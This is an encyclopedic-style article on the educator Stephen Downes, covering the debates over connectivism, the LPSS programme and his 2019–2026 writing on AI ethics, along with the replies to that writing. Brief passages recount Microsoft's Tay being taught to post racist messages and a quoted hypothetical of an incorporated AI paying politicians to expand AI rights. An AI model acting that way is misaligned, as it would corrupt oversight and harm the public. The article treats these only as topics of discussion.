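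Clarà and Barberà (2013) criticized connectivism in more detail in *Three problems with the connectivist conception of learning*. Downes answered their three criticisms in *On the Three or Four Problems of Connectivism*, along with a fourth they had made, that the theory had spread without academic review. He said that his work had been through peer review and cited his h-index of 22, meaning that at least 22 of his publications had each been cited at least 22 times. Those citations show that people read his work, but they don't show that referees had tested connectivism. Downes also argued that open criticism after publication works better than review by two or three anonymous referees.

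The first of the three problems goes back to Plato. If learning means recognising patterns, how can you recognise one before you know it is a pattern? Clarà and Barberà thought people must either be born with the concepts or get them from others, and they linked the problem to learners who feel lost in MOOCs. Downes replied that patterns can form by themselves. In the Game of Life, a computer model in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, complex shapes appear that nobody designed. Networks do learn to sort things without having the concepts first, so his theoretical argument is stronger. But he adds that a teacher who shows students shapes may find they have learned colours, which is a good reason to give lost learners some guidance.

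Clarà and Barberà also said that connectivism has too simple an idea of conversation. If a friend teaches you about France, you interact with your friend and not with France, so connectivism needs to explain how you learn about France. Downes said that the word "Paris" activates connections that also belong to "city" and "France", and that someone who has never been there can learn where the Louvre is by often hearing "Louvre" and "Paris" together. Hearing two names together is not enough to learn where something is, since people also mention Paris together with London. But language models have since learned many such facts from text alone, which supports his broader claim that a network can learn about a place from words.

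The last problem was how a concept can develop if it is a fixed pattern of connections. A four-year-old and a twenty-year-old both have the concept of a family, but it plays a very different part in their lives. Downes denied that the pattern is fixed. A concept can keep its name while its connections to other concepts change, just as a river remains the same river while its water changes. This answers the objection as Clarà and Barberà put it, but it does not explain why children's thinking tends to develop in a similar order, as in the stages described by the psychologist Jean Piaget, whom they had cited.

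They also said that the four conditions were compatible with many other theories, and Downes agreed. If so, the success or failure of a course like CCK08 cannot show whether connectivism is true.

### Learning and Performance Support Systems

After the first MOOC, Downes worked on personal learning environments, software that lets people keep their own learning tools and records instead of leaving them with a school or company. Managers shut down PLEARN, his first NRC project of this kind, too early in his view. In *Learning and Performance Support Systems* (2013), Downes announced a much larger project, a five-year programme of the same name (LPSS), which he would lead. Its budget was $19 million, or $22 million according to his curriculum vitae. LPSS was meant to let people study with any provider, at home, at work or at school, and get credit for it.

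The Government of Canada (2014) described the programme differently. Its release about the NRC's technology programmes presented LPSS as work with industrial partners to make training cheaper. In his slides for *Learning and Performance Support System*, Downes (2015) promised both an "individual learning path" and a service "tailored to industry needs". He later called LPSS an "ungainly attempt" to merge personal learning with performance support, which helps employees with a task when they need it. He says many people thought his team was building a recommendation engine.

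The first part the team substantially developed was a system for competencies, which are definitions of what a worker can do and what counts as evidence of it. It never had a wide release. It was an odd start for Downes, who was then arguing that experts recognise good work as a whole rather than measuring it against a list of outcomes.

His curriculum vitae lists the programme as ending in 2018. In an undated OLDaily item, Downes wrote that the NRC had discontinued it despite strong research and revenue of more than $1 million in the previous year. He gave no direct reason, but said the NRC still favoured corporate partners and revenue, as it had under Stephen Harper, prime minister until 2015. If so, the programme may have ended partly because that revenue was too low, since $19 million over five years is $3.8 million a year.

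He had also heard that the NRC would do no more work on e-learning, but from 2019 he worked on "distributed learning technologies" at its Digital Technologies Research Centre in Ottawa. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on virtual reality training for emergency crews who deal with dangerous goods.

Downes retired on 8 April 2026, the payday closest to his 67th birthday. He had served just under 25 years, too few for a full pension. In an FAQ he published that January, he called retiring "trading money for freedom" and said he would probably not have considered leaving if he could still have worked from home. He had to drive into the city at least three times a week. He wanted more time for cycling and hiking, and planned to keep developing his personal learning software even if nobody paid him for it.

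## AI ethics and AI in education, 2019 to 2026

On 29 November 2019, Downes gave a keynote on the ethics of learning analytics to two joint conferences on distance higher education in Teresina, Brazil. Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students to predict, assess or guide their learning. He said in *Ethics, Analytics and the Duty of Care* (2019) that definitions of ethical behaviour in the field had become increasingly complex, but that there "ought to be more than rules". He wanted ethics to show people how to do good rather than give them a way to judge each other. Over the next four years he used the same title for an open online course and a long journal article.

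### From codes to a moral sense

Downes read many ethical codes during this work. In September 2021, he went through a framework from Britain's Association for Learning Technology line by line (Downes, 2021). He objected to a line requiring members to comply with the law and their institution's policies, because he thought a professional should accept punishment from an employer or a government rather than do something unethical. He wrote that he had refused when people asked him for lists of course registrations.

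He also pointed out that "duty of care" has two meanings. In law, it is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. The other meaning, which interested Downes more, comes from the ethics of care, a family of theories, feminist in origin, that starts from relationships and particular situations instead of general rules. He too was sceptical of rules, but he rejected what he took to be its claim that the morality of caregivers is innate and sets the standard for everyone. The philosopher Nel Noddings describes a carer who feels what the other person is feeling, and Downes was not sure he was capable of that. After several years of work on the concept, he was still not sure he understood it.

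By July 2022 Downes had put the work he had done so far into the open course. *Ethics, Duty, Care* (2022), written for a conference in Berlin, describes a three-part inquiry. He had searched the literature for the uses of learning technology and the risks people had found in them. He had studied how the systems work and the decisions their developers make. He had also compared four approaches to ethics, based on virtues, consequences, duties and social contracts.

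In *Ethics, Analytics and the Duty of Care* (2023), an article of about fifty pages in an Italian journal of digital politics, Downes argues that none of the four approaches works for AI and analytics. People do not agree on what is good, and nobody can predict the consequences of a new system or undo the bad ones afterwards. Duties and contracts come as rules, which leave out context. For example, a rule against sharing student data would stop a college from passing a student's records to an employer, but it might also stop a tutor from telling a counsellor that the student had stopped coming to class.

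Downes concludes that ethics is "based on perception, not principle". People sense that an act is wrong without reasoning about it, much as they sense that they are losing their balance. He takes the idea of moral sentiment from David Hume, but says that this sense has to be learned. People learn right from wrong by living among others who act well, as a sommelier learns to tell wines apart by tasting many of them. He thinks arguments do little because ethical people don't need them and unethical people will ignore them.

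The comparison with wine explains how someone could judge reliably without being able to state a rule. But moral judgements can't be checked the way a sommelier checks a guess against the label on the bottle. People who grow up among cruelty may learn to feel comfortable with it, and it is hard to tell them they have learned the wrong thing without appealing to some principle.

Downes sees the same kind of learning in AI, which is consistent with his earlier plan to write a dissertation on connectionism. Modern AI systems learn from large amounts of data rather than from rules, so a list of prohibitions does not suit them. They also reflect the people who supply the data. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after Twitter users taught it to post racist messages. He infers that a breakdown in the ethics of AI merely reflects a breakdown in society. This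 inference leaves out the developers, who choose the data and now also train their systems to refuse some requests.

His practical advice is to build an ethical culture instead of enforcing rules, to include people with different perspectives, and to use open discussion, art and drama to help people see things as others do. Diversity, openness and interaction are also three of his four conditions for a network that learns well. Above all, he told the Berlin conference, educators who want more ethical people must be better role models. This is sensible advice for developing students' ethics over several years, but it is less useful to a college that must decide this month whether to buy software that monitors students during exams.

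### "On ethical AI principles"

*On ethical AI principles* (2026) began as a post on Half an Hour on 29 May 2025. Downes had asked Google's AI search for the major principles of ethical AI, and it listed nine: fairness, transparency and explainability, accountability, privacy, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, human-centred design, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and sustainability. He argued against treating any of them as a settled ethical principle. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Open, Distance, and Digital Education*, vol. 3, no. 1, dated 4 August 2026. In its abstract, he concludes that no set of principles represents a consensus on the ethics of AI in education.

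He mainly criticized the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who with Josh Cowls had proposed a "unified framework" of five principles in 2019: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. He also criticized the policies, guidelines and laws that rely on such lists. In March 2026, a comment under Downes's name appeared below *MIT* (2026), a blog post about Floridi and Cowls's framework. It called the work ambitious but flawed, because not everyone supports every element and people start to disagree once the elements are defined more precisely.

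When he announced the paper in OLDaily, Downes argued that ethics cannot rest on shared principles because they are too vague to apply, they lack unanimous support, and the organisations that endorse them are willing to drop them when it suits them. According to Downes, his employer, then the NRC, "wants nothing to do with this paper", but he did not say what it objected to. In the 2025 post, he had criticised his employer for talking about AI safety while requiring him to drive to an office, when driving kills about 2,000 people a year in Canada.

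Fairness illustrates the first two reasons. Downes wrote that nobody wants to be fair to a disease, and nobody minds that the Olympics reward the fastest runners, though golf gives weaker players a handicap. Some people are born in Somalia and others in Switzerland, and the world's laws keep that unfairness in place. He thinks the real ethical choice is deciding where fairness applies. Privileged people usually make that decision, and others would make it differently.

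Suppose a college uses a program to choose 100 students from 200 applicants, half of them from well-funded schools and half from poor ones. It could take the 100 with the highest predicted marks, which treats every applicant alike. Or it could take 50 from each kind of school, which makes up for a disadvantage that applicants from poor schools did not choose. Both policies are fair in some sense, so the college cannot choose between them using only the principle "be fair".

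Downes is less convincing about John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Downes says Rawls assumed they would choose something like the existing meritocracy. But Rawls argued that they would allow only inequalities that helped the worst off, and he denied that the result would be a meritocracy.

On explainability, Downes says that an AI system does only basic mathematics, but that checking its calculations by hand would take several lifetimes. He says we explain other people's behaviour by their beliefs and motives, but AI ethicists do not want us to talk about machines that way. The best candidate he has seen is the counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have made the program produce result B instead of result A, but the answer depends on which alternatives one considers. He also doubts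 that explanations matter to ethics, since people judge the use of cars without understanding engines and enjoy a bratwurst without knowing how it was made.

His third reason is the weakest. He argues, for instance, that if security were a universal value, nobody would use "password123" as a password. But people who choose bad passwords still want their savings to be safe. They are careless or in a hurry, so their passwords are poor evidence of what they value. His better example is a research project on an Indigenous community in the north. The researcher promised to destroy the data afterwards, but another department insisted on keeping it so that researchers could be held accountable. Privacy and accountability conflicted, and in his experience the side with more power usually wins such disputes.

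Downes concludes that these lists are about which behaviour we can persuade or force other people to adopt, which he considers politics. He says he has nothing against politics "except when it pretends to be ethics". For him, ethics is personal and consists of what he will allow himself to do and what he will resist.

### The replies

Two of the paper's reviewers answered it in the same issue. The editors thought such a position should not stand alone, according to the editorial, *From the origins of distance education to ethical AI in ODDE* (Zawacki-Richter, Slagter van Tryon and colleagues, 2026). One of the reviewers, Jon Dron of Athabasca University, had asked for changes to the draft, but Downes politely declined most of them, saying he would have to write a new paper.

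In *A matter of principle* (2026), Dron and his colleague Stella George reply that Downes treats principles as if they were laws, when almost nobody expects a principle to mean the same thing everywhere. Everyone involved understands that "do no harm" applies differently in a boxing match and a kindergarten. Principles often conflict, but naming them helps people see what they disagree about and negotiate. Dron and George call principles "boundary objects", things that different communities can share while understanding them differently.

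This is a good account of how people discuss ethics, but it does not fully answer Downes, who was also writing about policy. Dron and George give the European Union's data protection regulation as an example of principles that guide interpretation. But breaking one of that regulation's basic principles can itself lead to a heavy fine, so it matters a great deal who decides what such a principle means.

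They also say that Downes hardly discusses education, although he was writing for an education journal. Teachers have power over students and a duty to look after them, and education is meant to change how people think. To show what he had missed, they compared his nine principles with lists from general AI ethics and from work on AI in education. They write that 9 of the resulting 20 principles appear only in the educational literature, but they mark only 7 in their table. These include teachers' professional judgement, children's rights and whether a tool rests on a sound theory of learning. The table also shows that Google's list did not name beneficence or autonomy, two of Floridi's five principles, so Downes did not fully test the framework he was attacking.

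Their third objection is that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, differs from earlier tools. It can use other tools itself, including language and software, and nobody can know in advance exactly what it will do. Downes had compared AI to a hammer and a gun, which do nothing until someone picks them up. Dron and George compare it instead to a pet dog. Owners must take reasonable steps to stop a dog from biting, and they are accountable if it does, but everyone knows that dogs sometimes act on their own.

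Even so, they agree with him about a good deal. They accept that explainability, accountability and privacy are ways of preventing harm rather than ethical principles in their own right, and they have similar doubts about human-centred design. In reply to his bratwurst example about explainability, they point to food inspectors and argue that customers do not need to know how a sausage was made as long as an expert can check it.

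Dagmar Monett of the Berlin School of Economics and Law is much more critical. In *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles* (2026), she first objects to Downes's definition of AI as tools that perform human functions such as summarising and translating, because she denies that machines can do these things. Downes has the better case here. He defined AI by what it does, not by whether it understands the text, and people use it every day to translate and summarise.

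Her objection to his method is stronger. Downes did not give his search terms, and Google's list did not credit the people who had developed the principles. He could have used published reviews, such as one from 2019 in which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined 84 sets of guidelines. They found growing agreement on five principles, but no single principle appeared in every document. Their review would have been better evidence for his conclusion than the list he used.

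On explainability, Monett replies that people need to know what led to a decision, not every calculation behind it. A rejected applicant might ask whether her address counted against her. The college could run the program again with a different address and see whether the result changed. This counterfactual test would give a clear but incomplete answer, because the program might also infer where she lives from the name of her school.

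Monett also finds that Downes repeatedly points out in the paper that society already ignores a principle, then asks why AI should be held to it. She calls this defeatist, which is a fair criticism of his argument, though not of his wishes, since he said in the 2025 post that he wished the world did value inclusion.

They also disagree about energy. Downes wrote that the power AI uses is "not even a rounding error" in humanity's total. Monett cites an estimate that AI systems caused 32.6 to 79.7 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, a range that includes New York City's annual emissions. Downes was right that the share is small, but at about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the roughly 38 billion tons the world emits each year from energy, it is still large enough to count.

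Downes answered all three authors in one paragraph of OLDaily on 22 May 2026. He read Dron and George as essentially agreeing with his point that principles are not universal. He quoted Monett's criticism of his definition but did not respond to it. He repeated that some of the principles, such as explainability and accountability, are not ethical principles. He did not address the objections about education or generative AI.

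### AI risk and regulation

If ethics is personal, then controlling AI is a job for law and politics. In early 2026, Downes wrote that the danger is that AI might become super-powerful, "just the way we allow some people to be", rather than super-intelligent. He quoted a scenario in which the richest person in the United States is an incorporated AI that pays politicians to extend the rights of AIs. He argued that if we can stop people from becoming that powerful, we can stop AIs too. Limits on wealth and political donations would help in that scenario, but they would do less against a system that gained power by breaking into computers.

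In another item from early 2026, Downes predicted that there would be many AI agents with different and sometimes competing agendas, rather than one system that takes over. He also praised an article for avoiding both hype and "apocalyptic fears". In July, he recommended a talk that argued superintelligence would not have large effects by itself, because decisions, testing and evaluation would still take time outside the laboratory.

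He has also commented on whose values an AI system should follow. This is a central question in AI alignment, the effort to make such systems act as people intend. The education researcher George Veletsianos suggested that instructional designers steer language models towards particular values. Downes replied that we might become uncomfortable with letting one designer's values outweigh the "thousands or millions of voices" in the training data. This fits his view that knowledge belongs to the whole network. But a majority of those voices can also be wrong, as he recognised in the case of Tay.

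In an undated item, Downes said that AI researchers should not decide what is ethical because they do not know enough about ethics, and that the companies and institutions that fund the research should take responsibility for it. In a March 2026 podcast, *Unpacking the Ethics of AI in Education* (Downes and Cain, 2026), he and the host, Geoff Cain, discussed how education policy concentrates on risk and largely overlooks the duty of care. Elsewhere, Downes agreed that current AI systems are designed to keep people talking, not to help them learn, and said that educators should decide what they want to use before they make rules for it. That order is difficult to follow now that most students already use AI.

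### Tutors, teachers and groups

Downes is sceptical about AI tutors because he thinks any tutor, human or not, belongs to a model in which someone instructs and someone else absorbs, and that education will not develop that way. He made this objection on 21 October 2026 in *A generation of non-thinkers*, commenting on an article by Mia Travers-Hayward, who had argued that AI tutors cannot replace the care of a human teacher. Downes replied that it was "*way* too early" to say what AI can or cannot do in education. He wrote that people will still need care, but that whether they will need it from teachers is "debatable".

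Downes is more cautious about AI's limits than about the future of teaching, which he predicted in the same paragraph. In January, he had written an essay on resilience for Elon University under the even bolder headline that if leaders, educators and professionals were still needed, it would be a sign that the AI revolution had failed (Downes, 2026).

He also rejects the idea that AI makes people stop thinking. The blogger Wouter Groeneveld had written that he turns off his brain whenever he asks a chatbot to do something. In *More Wasted Words On GenAI* (26 November 2026), Downes answered that anyone who does this is the problem, "not the technology". But Monett cites a 2024 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school students in Turkey. Students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17 percent worse on an exam without it than students who had never used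 one. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the loss, so the design of the tool mattered as well as the student's attitude.

Downes prefers to think of AI as one part of a larger network. In *Some things I have learned about generative AI* (September 2026), he agreed with Dron that people who use AI are redistributing their thinking among people, tools and processes rather than offloading it. They still have to judge the results. In October, commenting on *Why AI doesn't replace education* (2026), he said learners must be able to set AI reasoning against human experience.

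In "Collective Learning", written that same month, he wanted groups to improve together without anyone grading the individual. An AI tutor that adapts to one student at a time does not help with that and may get in the way. Dron and George note that a student can gain a lot by using a chatbot to fill gaps left by a class, but that a lesson that depends on everyone taking part may stop working if many students do this. They think teachers can usually fix this by paying more attention to what their students are doing.
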